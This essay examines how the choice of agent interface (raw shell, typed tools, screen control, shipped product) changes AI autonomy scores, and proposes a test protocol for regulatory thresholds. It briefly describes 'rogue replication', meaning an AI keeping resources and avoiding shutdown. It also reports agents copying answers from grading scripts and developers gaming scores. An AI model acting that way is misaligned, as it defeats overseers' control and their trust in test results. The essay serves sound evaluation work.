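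METR also depended on OpenAI for information about better tools. OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any internal tools or elicitation techniques known to improve performance drastically, and METR treated this as true for its assessment without verifying it independently. An outside tester can try several public harnesses but can't search for one that exists only inside a company.

None of this changed METR's conclusion in 2025, because the margin was large. Its pessimistic projection for OpenAI's models was a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and it considered even 20 hours too short for the catastrophic risks it was studying. It also expected agents to do worse on messy real work than on its tasks. Horizons have since grown a great deal, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reach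 up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. The task sets differ, so this figure is not directly comparable with METR's 2025 figures, but evaluators can no longer count on such a large margin to absorb an error in the choice of harness.

### Different measures of autonomy

The word "autonomy" covers several measurements, and each depends on the interface differently. A time horizon measures task difficulty. METR warns that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can work alone for two hours, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Doing many short tasks in a row doesn't lengthen the horizon. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

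The proposal to limit how many actions an agent may take before a person steps in relies on a count that the agent can lower by bundling actions into a script. Bundling can't by itself change METR's difficulty rating, because that rating is based on the length of the task, which stays the same. The interface affects METR's measure only through the agent's chance of success. Task length is therefore a better basis for a capability threshold, though a limit on actions may still be useful for supervising a particular product.

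METR also uses two definitions based on what an AI system could bring about. One is that the system could make AI researchers more than ten times as fast, or otherwise cause a rapid increase in AI capabilities. The other is "rogue replication", a system's ability to acquire and keep the resources it needs to operate independently of people, and to avoid being shut down.

These outcomes can require skills that the test tasks don't cover. METR's time-horizon suite consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. A system trying to obtain money or computing resources might also have to use websites designed for people. Strong results with a shell would be only partial evidence that it could do so.

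### A limit based on text prediction

Another proposal does not require choosing an interface. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that AI companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and discussing the measure's strengths and weaknesses.

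Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. For a text of N tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(token i | the tokens before it).

A lower loss means the model gave higher probabilities to the tokens that came next. Researchers often express the loss L as perplexity, which is e^L. The model doesn't act on a computer during this test, so it needs no shell, tools or screen.

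But pretraining loss leaves out much of what makes a model a good agent. Kaplan notes that it can help forecast a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. In Thangarajah and colleagues' results, fine-tuning nearly doubled one Qwen model's score in OpenHands. Both versions had the same pretraining, so a limit based on pretraining loss would have treated them identically. Such a limit might help companies slow down together, but it can't show what a finished model can do unaided.

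### Where two testers would differ

Two testers who receive the same model and the same instruction to use state-of-the-art elicitation may choose different harnesses. Both might follow METR's approach and try several harnesses on a small set of development tasks, but one might include an in-house harness while the other considers only the developer's product. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the choice of harness could have meant a measured time horizon of nearly three hours or less than one hour.

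The testers could also choose different harnesses from identical lists. Suppose each runs two harnesses once on 20 development tasks, 13% of tasks flip between pass and fail from one run to the next, and one harness is truly 5 points better. The standard error of the difference in scores is √(0.13/20), or about 8 points. If ties are settled by coin toss, each tester would pick the weaker harness roughly a quarter of the time. More tasks or repeated runs would reduce this risk, but an instruction to elicit strongly doesn't specify how many are enough.

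The instruction also leaves open how to combine the results. One tester might report the score from a single harness, while the other takes the better result on each task. The second method can inflate the figure. When METR combined the best agent for each task into one imaginary agent, the time horizon came out at about 10 hours. METR used this figure only to check how long a horizon its tasks could measure, and it warned that the method favors whichever agent was luckiest on each task. A tester who applied the same method across harnesses could still say they were trying to minimize under-elicitation.

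## Which interface a threshold test should assume

A test standard has to specify the interface if two testers can follow the same instruction and reach different verdicts on a model. The right interface depends on what the rule covers. A threshold on what a model can do unaided should probably use the model's highest score across a small, fixed set of interfaces that includes a raw shell, because no single interface is reliable for every model. A rule about one product should use that product's own tools.

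### Five candidates

A standard could specify a raw shell, a fixed set of curated tools, or graphical control only. It could also accept the interface the developer's product ships with, or require tests on several interfaces and use the best score.

| Candidate | What it can miss | Comparability between models and over time | Room for gaming | Cost | Tasks that need a screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
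| Raw shell | Skills of models trained on other tools | Fairly good | Some, through training | Low | Mostly out of reach |
| Fixed curated tools | Work for which the catalogue has no tool | Fairly good until the catalogue changes | Some, through training | Someone has to write the tools | Mostly out of reach |
| Graphical control only | Scripted and bulk work | Fairly good with fixed screen settings | Some, through training | High, because attempts are slow | Covered |
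| The shipped product | Anything the product blocks | Poor | A lot, since the developer designs the interface | Low, with no harness to build | Depends on the product |
| Best of a small set | Less than any one member | Fairly good if the set is fixed | Least | Roughly the sum of its members | Covered if one member has a screen |

How a developer would game a test depends on the result it wants, and on a leaderboard it wants a high score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In the paper's simulation, testing ten versions raised the best rating by about 100 points. In its experiments on the site, testing more than one version gave an advantage even when the versions were identical.

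A threshold that brings extra duties reverses the incentive, because a developer that wants to avoid them prefers a low score. If the test uses the shipped product, the developer can ship one with few tools. If the test uses only a shell, the developer could leave shell practice out of training, but then its model would be worse at the coding work that many customers pay for. That makes a shell test harder to game than a product test, though a developer might still get a low shell score without intending to, as Mistral's result suggests.

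The shipped product also changes often. Liu and Han note that popular harnesses have more than two releases a day. The effect on scores may be small, since Claude Opus 5 solved nearly as many hard tasks as usual when they ran it in a year-old release of Claude Code. They also cite a study in which 35 consecutive releases of one harness brought no significant gain for a fixed model but nearly doubled its token use. That extra use could lower the score under a tight token budget.

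Using the same interface every time does not guarantee a fair comparison over time. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9 points lower than its predecessor, Opus 4.1, when both used CORE-Bench's own agent, but 36 points higher when both used Claude Code. A regulator who tracked progress only with the benchmark's agent would have seen the decline and missed the large improvement. The decline could be chance, but the improvement is far too large for that. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the benchmark's team had assumed models and harnesses were only loosely coupled, so one harness would work for all models. The team now doubts this and is considering harnesses that suit particular models.

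Comparisons between models have the same weakness. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, in *Just a Wrapper?*, used the same team's leaderboard data to check whether models keep their order when the harness changes. On GAIA, a benchmark of browsing and reasoning questions, the rank correlation between two harnesses (Kendall's τ) was 0.17. This means two randomly chosen models have about a 58% chance, (1 + τ)/2, of staying in the same order, compared with 50% if the rankings were unrelated. Some of this reshuffling must be noise, because nearly all the leaderboard's results come from single runs. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, the order mostly held.

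For code repair, the choice among harnesses that include a shell matters less. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports on three open-weight models that attempted 642 tasks in mini-SWE-agent and in two harnesses with typed tools, Pi and OpenCode. The harness explained 0.3% of the variation in outcomes, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. The exception was the model Inkling, which scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in Pi than in the other two harnesses. Typed tools can't fully explain that gap, because OpenCode has them too.

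There is also no neutral harness for a standard to specify. *When Agents Fail* (2026) ran four models in several harnesses, four times each, on 45 repair tasks. Codex CLI had the highest average for a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model, and OpenCode had the highest for MiniMax M3 and Kimi K2.7. With so few tasks, some of those rankings might change if the test were repeated, but a standard that required either harness could disadvantage some developers.

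### What each choice would miss at a 50% line

Suppose a rule applies to any model that completes at least half of a set of tasks. Each row below shows a model that would meet this threshold through one interface but not through another.

| Interface in the test | Model and tasks | Score in the test | Score another way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw shell | Mistral-Medium-3.5, SWE-bench Verified | 45.4% | 68.6% with typed tools added |
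| Typed tools only | Claude Opus 4.8, TheAgentCompany | 24.1% | 50.6% with a raw shell |
| The benchmark's own agent | Claude Opus 4.5, CORE-Bench | 42.2% | 77.8% in Claude Code |
| The developer's product | Claude Opus 4.1, CORE-Bench | 42.2% | 51.1% with the benchmark's agent |
| Graphical control only | Claude Sonnet 4, code-editor tasks | 22.9% | 50.7% with file and shell tools added |
| Ready-made command-line skills | GPT-5.4, desktop tasks | 24.3% | 59.1% with graphical control |
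| Shell and typed tools together | Nemotron-3 550B, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 44.9% | 50.6% with a raw shell |

These cases appear here because their scores fall on either side of 50%, so they show that every choice can fail but are little evidence of how often. The gap between two scores gives a rough estimate, because it equals the chance that a line would fall between them if a legislator placed it at random between 0 and 100%. That chance is 23% for Mistral, 36% for Opus 4.5 and 6% for Nemotron.

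The strength of the evidence also varies between rows, and the gaps for Nemotron and Opus 4.1 could be chance. Mak and colleagues give Opus 4.8's shell score a 95% interval of 43.1% to 58.0%, so the shell result can't establish that the model is above the threshold. But the interval for its typed-tools score ends at 30.5%. A tester with the shell would report a model close to the threshold, while a tester with only typed tools would report one far below it. A regulator would probably respond to those two reports very differently.

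Some models would cross a 50% threshold whichever harness the standard named. In Liu and Han's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 36 and 38 of 45 hard tasks (80% to 84%) in every harness.

This suggests that testers can save money by starting with the cheapest interface and stopping if the model exceeds the threshold by a wide margin, since no other interface could change the verdict. They need to test a second interface only if the score is lower.

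### Taking the best of several interfaces

The highest score is a sensible summary when the rule is about ability, because a low score through one interface is only weak evidence that a model lacks a skill. Adding a bad harness also can't lower the highest score, so developers and testers would have less reason to argue over whether each harness is fair to each model.

The drawback is that the highest of several noisy scores is too high on average. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured the noise by running each set-up ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings per model. The standard deviation across identical runs ranged from about 0.7 to 1.8 points, and setting the temperature to zero did not eliminate the variation.

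Take 1.5 points as a typical figure, and suppose that a model's true score is the same in three harnesses. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the expected value of the best of k runs is

true score + cₖ × 1.5 points,

where cₖ is about 0.56 for two runs, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten. The best of three therefore overstates the true score by about 1.3 points, and the best of ten by about 2.3.

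An error of 1.3 points matters when a model's true score is close to the threshold. A model with a true score of 49% would reach 50% in a single run about 25% of the time, and in at least one of three runs 58% of the time. The error is larger on small benchmarks. With 45 tasks and a flip rate of 13%, the standard deviation of one run is about 3.8 points, and the best of three runs overstates the score by about 3.2 points.

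A developer that wanted a low score could run a test three times privately and report the worst result, which would understate the model's score by 1.3 points.

The tester can fix this by using the first runs only to choose the winning interface, then running that interface again and reporting the new score. The luck that helped it win doesn't carry over, so the overstatement disappears on average, and the 49% model is back to a 25% chance of crossing the threshold. If the interfaces truly differ, noise will sometimes lead the tester to pick one that isn't the best, so the reported score will be slightly below the true maximum. That seems acceptable, and more runs in the first round would reduce the shortfall.

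Related attempts sometimes need a smaller correction. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) studies what happens when a company privately tests many versions of a model and submits the best. Similar versions tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so luck raises the best score less. In the paper's examples, 27 related versions needed the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. The smaller correction doesn't apply to the run-to-run noise here, because that noise is independent between runs even when the model and tasks are the same.

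Even after a rerun, the winning harness may suit this particular set of tasks and do less well on others. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI-testing bodies, advises evaluators to tune a test on one set of items and report results on another. It formally excludes agent tests but says that many of its practices apply to them. As a rule of thumb, it suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the items for the final result. On TheAgentCompany that would leave only 35 to 52 tasks, too few to tell with any confidence which side of a threshold a nearby model falls on. When the choice is among three or four ready-made interfaces, it makes sense to reverse the split and save most of the tasks for the final run.

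"Best score" also has to mean the best overall score for one interface, not the best result on each task. If two runs each pass a share p of the tasks, and a share f pass in only one of the runs, then p + f/2 of the tasks pass at least once. With p at 48% and f at 13%, two identical runs would together pass 54.5% of the tasks, although neither the model nor the interface had improved. Bjarnason and colleagues report that a coding model called DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on a first attempt, 52.9% in at least one of five attempts, and only 15.5% in all five. It would pass a 50% threshold if one success in five attempts were enough, but would fall far short if the threshold required dependable unaided work.

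Testing several interfaces is often affordable. At Liu and Han's prices, running Claude Opus 5.5 once on the 45 hard tasks costs about $18 in one harness and $54 in three, and rerunning the best one brings the total to about $72. On TheAgentCompany, testing Opus 4.8 with both typed tools and a shell costs about $273, including $64 for the shell. Long graphical tasks cost much more, and so does the staff time needed to make each harness work properly with each model. Those two costs are the main reason to limit the number of interfaces.

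Giving the model a shell, typed tools and a screen together would avoid the extra runs and most of the large losses in the 50% table, since each loss came from something missing. But extra tools can distract a model or slow it down, and the largest Nemotron in Fan and colleagues' tests did slightly worse on SWE-bench with the full tools than with bash alone. The combined interface is a good one to try first, but it shouldn't be the only test for a model that scores just under the threshold.

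### The case for testing what people use

The main objection to taking the maximum is that a threshold should describe systems people use. Lewis argues that evaluations should test a model and its harness as one system, because the harness changes what the same model can accomplish. On that view, a score reached through a harness that nobody uses does not describe a real system. NAAIMES likewise says that test conditions should be as close to real use as practical, and that eliciting a capability does not always mean looking for its upper limit.

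The search for the maximum also has no natural end. After the CORE-Bench team published its first score for Opus 4.5, the researcher Nicholas Carlini sent in the much better Claude Code set-up only about a week later. Nobody can rule out a still better harness, so a company that had to find the true maximum could never finish testing or be sure that it had complied with the rule.

This is a good argument against an open-ended duty but a much weaker one against a fixed list. If the standard lists which interfaces count, the tester tests only those and reports the best score. That score may be below the model's true maximum, and the standard should state that this is acceptable. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, similarly suggests standardizing what agents may and may not use in individual benchmarks, partly to make results from different evaluators more comparable.

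Agents already have a shell outside of tests, in coding products such as Claude Code and Codex. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists a command line, a Python interpreter and internet access among the ordinary ways to bring out a model's abilities. If customers can choose among several harnesses, some of them already use the best one, or soon will.

The objection is strongest when the harm comes from ordinary use. If a regulator wants to know how often an office assistant makes mistakes that staff have to correct, the test should run the assistant as staff use it, even if another harness would produce a higher score.

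### Does a narrow catalogue make a system a tool?

A developer whose product can call only six approved functions might argue that the product is a tool, not an autonomous agent, and that the same model's high score with a shell is therefore irrelevant.

This argument has some merit, because a catalogue limits an agent to functions that the deploying company has authorized. Mak and colleagues recommend a bare shell where a company can isolate the code that the agent runs. They recommend restricted programs that call functions from a fixed catalogue where security or compliance rules require a catalogue.

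A short list of tools does not necessarily limit an agent much. Agents whose only tool was `api_call` did as well on business platforms as agents with a terminal, so a regulator would have to look at what each tool can do.

A catalogue also limits the kinds of action an agent can take, but it doesn't limit how long the agent works or require a person to check the results. An agent whose only tool pays invoices could pay thousands of them overnight without review. A rule meant to keep people in charge of decisions therefore needs to limit unsupervised action as well as tools.

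More importantly, the restriction belongs to the deployed system and not to the model, so it ends when someone connects a shell.

How easily that can happen depends on who controls the model. Anyone can connect a shell to a model whose weights are public, and a customer with ordinary API access can usually do it too. If a company offers a model only inside a closed product, outsiders can't easily add tools, but the company's staff can. Keeping good harnesses secret would not help much, because a simple shell loop is easy to write and, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, the software behind Claude Code has already leaked by accident.

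So a catalogue can justify treating a product as a tool, as long as someone checks that the catalogue hasn't changed. AISI suggests retesting a system after significant changes, such as linking new tools to the model. Even an unchanged catalogue doesn't show that the model lacks the abilities a shell would reveal.

### Matching the interface to the rule

Gundlach and colleagues propose that leaderboards use the harness people will actually deploy when measuring how models will perform in typical use, and take the best result from several harnesses when measuring the most models can do in favourable conditions. The same principle works for thresholds, because some rules concern a product and others concern a model.

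If a hospital wants a scheduling assistant to make changes without a person approving each one, it needs to know whether the assistant works safely enough with its current tools and permissions. The test should therefore use the interface the assistant ships with, and should be repeated whenever the assistant gets a new tool. The hospital can learn little about missed appointments from a high score that the same model gets with a shell.

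When a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't control which tools other people connect afterwards. The same is largely true when it offers the model through an API, or if someone steals the weights. Decisions about publishing weights, offering API access and protecting against theft therefore need the model's best score across a set of interfaces. A threshold on automated AI research inside a company needs it too, since the company's researchers can give a model any software they have.

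Some rules call for both results. The EU code of practice covers both expected use and misuse, according to Future of Life Institute's summary. A provider with a restricted product could report the product's score for expected use and the best score across the set of interfaces for misuse. An average of the two scores would not measure capability in either case.

A regulator that only wants to follow a trend can use one fixed interface, which costs less and avoids selection. The raw shell is the best candidate for software work because it is simple and belongs to no developer. But the CORE-Bench case shows that the regulator should occasionally run new models through a second harness, in case the fixed one has stopped suiting them.

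For a threshold on a model, a reasonable set today would contain three interfaces:

- a raw shell
- a shell with ordinary tools for reading, searching and editing files
- a screen with mouse and keyboard, with a shell beside it, for tasks that need one

The second should run in a well-tested public harness, and the developer should be allowed to add its own. The tester would then rerun the highest-scoring interface and use the score from the rerun for the threshold. A developer that wants a low score therefore gains nothing by adding a poor harness, though it could still withhold a good one.

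With Claude Code as the harness for Claude models, this set would probably have caught six of the seven cases in the 50% table. The likely exception is Opus 4.1, which crossed the line only with the benchmark's own agent. The set will probably do somewhat worse on new models, because it was chosen with knowledge of how the old ones failed.

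## How to write the interface into a test standard

Two laboratories can name the same three interfaces and still run different tests. For example, OpenCode's search tools download a program the first time an agent uses them, and the download fails without internet access. Liu and Han installed the program in advance. When they left it out, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved five fewer of the 45 hard tasks. A gap that small could be due to chance, but two laboratories that both reported "OpenCode, no network" could still have tested different tools.

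### Settings to fix

The table lists what a standard should specify, with examples from published tests. The example for computing resources comes from *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to make programs run faster.

| Setting | What to write down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Names, arguments, descriptions and error messages | Epoch AI: a shell, a file editor and a patch tool |
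| Versions | Exact releases of the model, harness and task environment | Liu and Han: mini-SWE-agent 2.4.6 |
| Model settings | Provider, reasoning effort and randomness | Fan and colleagues: temperature 0 |
| Output returned | Maximum length, and which part the harness drops | Fan and colleagues: 24,000 characters per result |
| Cut-off responses | Length limit, and whether the harness asks the model to continue | Fan and colleagues: 16,384 tokens per turn |
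| Context management | Window size, and when and how the harness shortens old messages | Fan and colleagues: remove old results at 60% of the usable window, summarize at 85% |
| Limits | Steps, tokens and time, and whether the model knows them | Epoch AI: 2 million new tokens and 20 million cached ones, with a reminder each turn |
| Computing resources | Processor cores and memory | *Accelerate Bench*: 4 or 8 cores, 4 to 32 GiB of memory |
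| Network and accounts | Reachable addresses and available credentials | Liu and Han: only the model and a source of software packages |

Tool descriptions are hard to keep identical because model providers accept different formats. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, report that OpenAI's API rejects an argument defined as a dictionary with values of any type, while Google's software accepts dictionaries. A standard can avoid this by using only argument types that every provider accepts. It also has to specify how strictly the harness reads tool calls that a model writes as plain text, because one harness may reject a call over a stray comma while another repairs it.

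The provider matters even when the model is the same. According to Zhu and colleagues, Microsoft's content filter on Azure may block a request that OpenAI's own API accepts, which can look like a failure by the model. The prompt should also state that nobody will reply. When METR ran GPT-5 in Codex, the model ended many attempts by offering further help to a user who didn't exist.

Context management matters much less when the window is large. Fan and colleagues found that without it, 78.7% of SWE-bench attempts overflowed a 32,000-token window, compared with 8.7% for a 128,000-token window. Managing the context raised scores by an average of 35.7 points with the small window and 2.7 with the large one. If a standard specifies a large window, its other choices about context therefore matter less.

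Equal step limits are not entirely fair, because harnesses count steps differently. In Liu and Han's tests, the 300-step limit covered only the main conversation, so a harness that started helper agents could make extra model calls. Vats and Golev capped two harnesses at 40 turns but had no way to set a cap in OpenCode, where 12% to 29% of attempts exceeded 40 turns. It is better to set the step limit high and use token and time limits to constrain the agent.

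Computing resources can change scores as much as some interfaces do. According to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six resource allocations and found a 6-point gap in scores between the largest and the smallest. Up to about three times the resources listed for each task, the extra capacity mainly prevented crashes, and infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% with no significant rise in scores. Resources beyond that helped agents solve problems they could not solve before. A standard should therefore state both the memory that every attempt receives and the higher limit at which the system stops it.

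### Equal access to the network and accounts

Every interface in a comparison needs the same access to websites, files and accounts. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful fixes on SWE-bench Pro came from looking up the existing fix. The model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when Cursor restricted internet access and hid the later history of the code. If a tester allowed that access through the shell but not through the typed tools, the 14-point difference would look like an advantage of the shell.

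If the graphical agent starts with a browser signed in to a company's accounts, the shell agent needs a key with the same permissions. Otherwise, the test compares their access rather than the interfaces' ease of use.

Agents should not have access to the grader. For graphical tests, *cua-speedrun* (2026) runs the agent and the desktop in separate sandboxes and uses software independent of the agent to prepare and score the task. This setup would also make it harder for a shell agent to copy answers from grading scripts, as some of Mak and colleagues' agents did during development.

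### Checks before a score counts

A tester should first run each task's reference solution through the grader to find tasks that nobody could pass. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. If all of those were impossible, a perfect agent would score about 70%, so no model could reach a threshold of 75%.

Both laboratories should also use the same list of tasks. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they don't run reliably on its computers, and it notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 for o3 and o4-mini. Leaving out 16 tasks could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and usually by far less, but there is no reason to allow even that difference near a threshold.

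The tester should then try the whole set-up on tasks known to be solvable. If a familiar model has a 95% chance of solving each of 20 easy tasks, it would fail four or more by chance less than 2% of the time, so that many failures would be a good reason to stop and look for a fault. Both laboratories should run this trial through each interface. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) applies a similar idea to small coding agents by checking whether a local set-up reproduces the results of one hosted scorer.

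During the real test, the tester should count calls to tools that don't exist. The smallest Nemotron lost two-thirds of its shell-only Terminal-Bench attempts to such calls. The harness should answer each one with a list of the available tools and let the attempt continue. Zhang and colleagues propose a related measure, the share of model outputs that the harness can read without repairing them. Any warning level would be somewhat arbitrary, but it seems reasonable to investigate when 5% of attempts end after an unreadable or impossible call.

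The tester should also count attempts that end without any action on the task, such as editing a file or changing a record, and compare their share across interfaces for the same model. In Fan and colleagues' SWE-bench tests, Mistral ended far more attempts without an edit when it had only a shell than when it had the full tools, which points to a problem with the shell version. A high share on one interface doesn't always mean that the interface is at fault, since the smallest Nemotron ended 27.8% of its attempts without an edit even with the full tools.

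An attempt can also end normally after achieving very little. *When Agents Fail* measures a "valid completion rate", the share of attempts that end normally and leave something the grader can score, whether or not it is correct. On a benchmark of multi-day office work, Kimi K2.7 had a 100% rate in Codex CLI but scored 12.0 out of 100. In OpenCode, it had an 88% rate and scored 70.4. A tester who checked only for crashes would have trusted the Codex result more.

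Testers can explain a gap like that only by reading the trajectories. They should read a sample of tasks that failed in the weaker interface and passed elsewhere, plus an equal number with the opposite result. If they read only the weaker interface's failures, they would find faults that lowered its score but miss faults that raised it. A suspicious pattern may also not be the cause of the gap. Kimi scored just as badly in Pi, where 40.5% of its attempts contained a response that planned an action but produced none. But those attempts scored less than 1.3 points below the rest, so the missing actions can't explain most of the gap.

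A tester who finds and fixes a fault has to repeat the whole run, because rerunning only the failures gives the model extra chances. The standard should also state in advance which attempts to discard. *Accelerate Bench* leaves out attempts interrupted by a provider's API failure but scores those in which the agent itself used up the memory. This is sensible as long as every interface has enough memory for ordinary work.

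### A worked protocol

Suppose a test has 450 tasks that an agent can complete from a command line and 100 that need a screen. The standard's authors should sort the tasks beforehand by asking whether a competent person with only a shell could do each one. The tests would then run as follows:

| Stage | Interface | Tasks | Runs | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | Raw shell | 450 | 2 | 900 |
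| First round | Shell with file tools | 450 | 2 | 900 |
| First round | Screen, mouse and keyboard, with a shell | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Final run | The better of the two command-line interfaces | 450 | 1 | 450 |
| Total | | | 7 | 2,450 |

The score for the command-line tasks comes only from the final run, because the first-round scores were partly the basis for choosing the winner. The screen tasks involve no such choice, so both runs count. The overall score weights the two parts by their number of tasks.

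Two runs per interface are a compromise between cost and reliability, given the variation Bjarnason and colleagues found between identical runs. If 13% of tasks switch between pass and fail across identical runs, the first round has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 3.4 points between the two command-line interfaces. If only 7% switch, it has the same chance of detecting a difference of about 2.5 points. When the true difference is smaller, the tester may pick the wrong interface, but this will usually change the score by less than the detectable difference.

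The overall score should fall within about 2 points of the model's true average on these tasks 95% of the time. A model that scores within that margin of the threshold needs more runs. Three more final runs on the command-line tasks would reduce the margin to about 1.2 points. The standard should fix the number of extra runs in advance, or a tester could stop as soon as the result looked convenient.

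The 2,250 command-line attempts would cost about $900 at the prices Liu and Han report for Claude Opus 5.5 on hard repair tasks. The graphical attempts and the staff time would probably cost more.

Developers should be allowed to submit their own interface for the command-line tasks, with the same network access, accounts and limits. The tester would run it twice, adding 900 attempts. A submitted interface should be able to raise the final score but never lower it. Simply rerunning the winner of the first round doesn't guarantee this, because a weak interface could win that round by luck, do badly in the final run, and replace a better result.

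If the developer's interface scores highest, the tester should therefore rerun both it and the best standard interface, then use the higher score. This adds 450 attempts. It also brings back a little of the upward bias that the final run was supposed to remove, about 0.7 points on the command-line tasks if the two interfaces are equally good. Both drawbacks seem acceptable in return for a promise that developers can rely on.

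A developer that wants to stay below a threshold won't use this right, so the standard could require developers to declare any interface they know to be much better, similar to the assurance OpenAI gave METR in 2025.

Zhu and colleagues object to comparing models in commercial harnesses, because companies design these harnesses around their own models. They would test every model in the same neutral harness. That is a good rule for ranking models, and a regulator that also wants a ranking can use the raw-shell scores. But an autonomy threshold depends on whether one model can do the work, so a harness that suits that model does not give it an unfair advantage.

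### What testers should publish

Zhang and colleagues propose that every agent score come with a "Harness Card", a form with seven parts:

- **Execution:** the sandbox, file and network access, and limits on time and steps
- **Tools:** the tool list, argument formats and error messages
- **Context:** the window size and the rules for shortening, retrieving and storing messages
- **Scheduling:** the control loop, retries and stopping rules
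- **Observability:** the logs, and whether someone can check failures afterwards
- **Verification:** output parsing, self-checks and tests
- **Governance:** permissions, passwords and points at which a person must approve an action

Researchers tested three models in three harnesses on 100 repair tasks, running each combination twice. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13.0 points, while changing the model moved it by 2.5 to 5.0. The differences between models are small partly because the researchers picked models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard. But the harness differences are large enough to show why the harness settings recorded with a test result matter.

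The card would be a good start for a test standard, but its minimum fields don't include processor cores, memory or version numbers. It also can't replace the software. The team's example card describes context management as a 32,000-token limit, summaries of old steps, and a search that retrieves five earlier steps. Two laboratories could follow that description and still produce different summaries. A standard should therefore publish the code for its interfaces and the exact task environments, with the card as a guide. *Reasoning Is More Than the Model* presents AlphaDiana, which similarly puts harnesses, environments, scorers, budgets and logging into one shared framework.

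Closed products make full disclosure harder. Liu and Han's logs did not contain Claude Code's system prompt or tool descriptions, so they estimated the combined length of the two from the size of the first request. A developer that submits a closed harness could give the code to the tester in confidence and publish only the card. Outsiders could not then repeat the test, which is one more reason to publish the standard interfaces' scores as well.

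The published results should include every run and the number of attempts the tester discarded. Vats and Golev also recommend reporting tokens per solved task, turns without any action, and a count of failures by type. These figures would help readers tell whether a low score came from the model, the interface or a limit.

### Changing the interface without losing the trend

A fixed interface will eventually stop suiting new models, so a standard needs a way to replace it. On February 12, 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, task environments and token limits of its SWE-bench Verified test and labeled the new version 2.0.0. When it re-evaluated key models, their performance improved "significantly". Its default graph now shows only results from version 2.0.0 onwards.

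Hiding the older results keeps readers from mistaking the upgrade for progress in the models. But Epoch AI changed three things at once, so the improvement can't be credited to the interface alone, and its changelog doesn't give the size of the increase. Models it didn't rerun also disappear from the default trend.

Zhu and colleagues recommend a similar system, in which every score carries a version number and nobody compares scores directly across versions. The computing benchmark MLPerf handles its updates this way. Maintainers would also discuss revisions in public and base them on documented faults. This works well for a leaderboard, but a legal threshold has to remain usable when the version changes, because a regulator can't simply declare this year's models incomparable with last year's.

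It can instead run the old and new versions on the same models. For each model m, the change is

d(m) = score in the new version − score in the old version.

Five models near the threshold, from several developers, would be a reasonable sample. With two runs per version on 450 tasks, this takes 9,000 attempts and can detect an average change of about 1.5 points. If all five scores change by about the same amount, the regulator can use the average to convert old scores, but if the changes clearly differ, no single conversion will work. On CORE-Bench, for example, the switch to Claude Code raised Claude Opus 4.5's score but lowered Opus 4.1's, so an average would have been wrong for both.

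When the changes differ that much, the regulator should retest any older model whose status under the rule still matters. To learn what caused the difference, it should change one part of the set-up at a time. Small updates need a check too. Epoch AI released three more versions within a month of the upgrade and didn't expect any of them to affect scores. Rerunning one or two models once would reveal a large effect, but not a small one.

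Even when scores can be converted reliably between interfaces, whether the threshold should move depends on why the regulator chose it. Suppose a new interface raises every model's score by 6 points and the old threshold was 50%. If the regulator chose 50% because a model that can do half of this work unaided is dangerous, the threshold should stay at 50%. The old test underestimated the models, and some of them should have been covered all along. But if the regulator chose 50% because a particular model scored 50% and seemed to mark the limit of acceptable risk, the threshold should rise to 56% to keep the same meaning. The standard should therefore record why the regulator chose the number.
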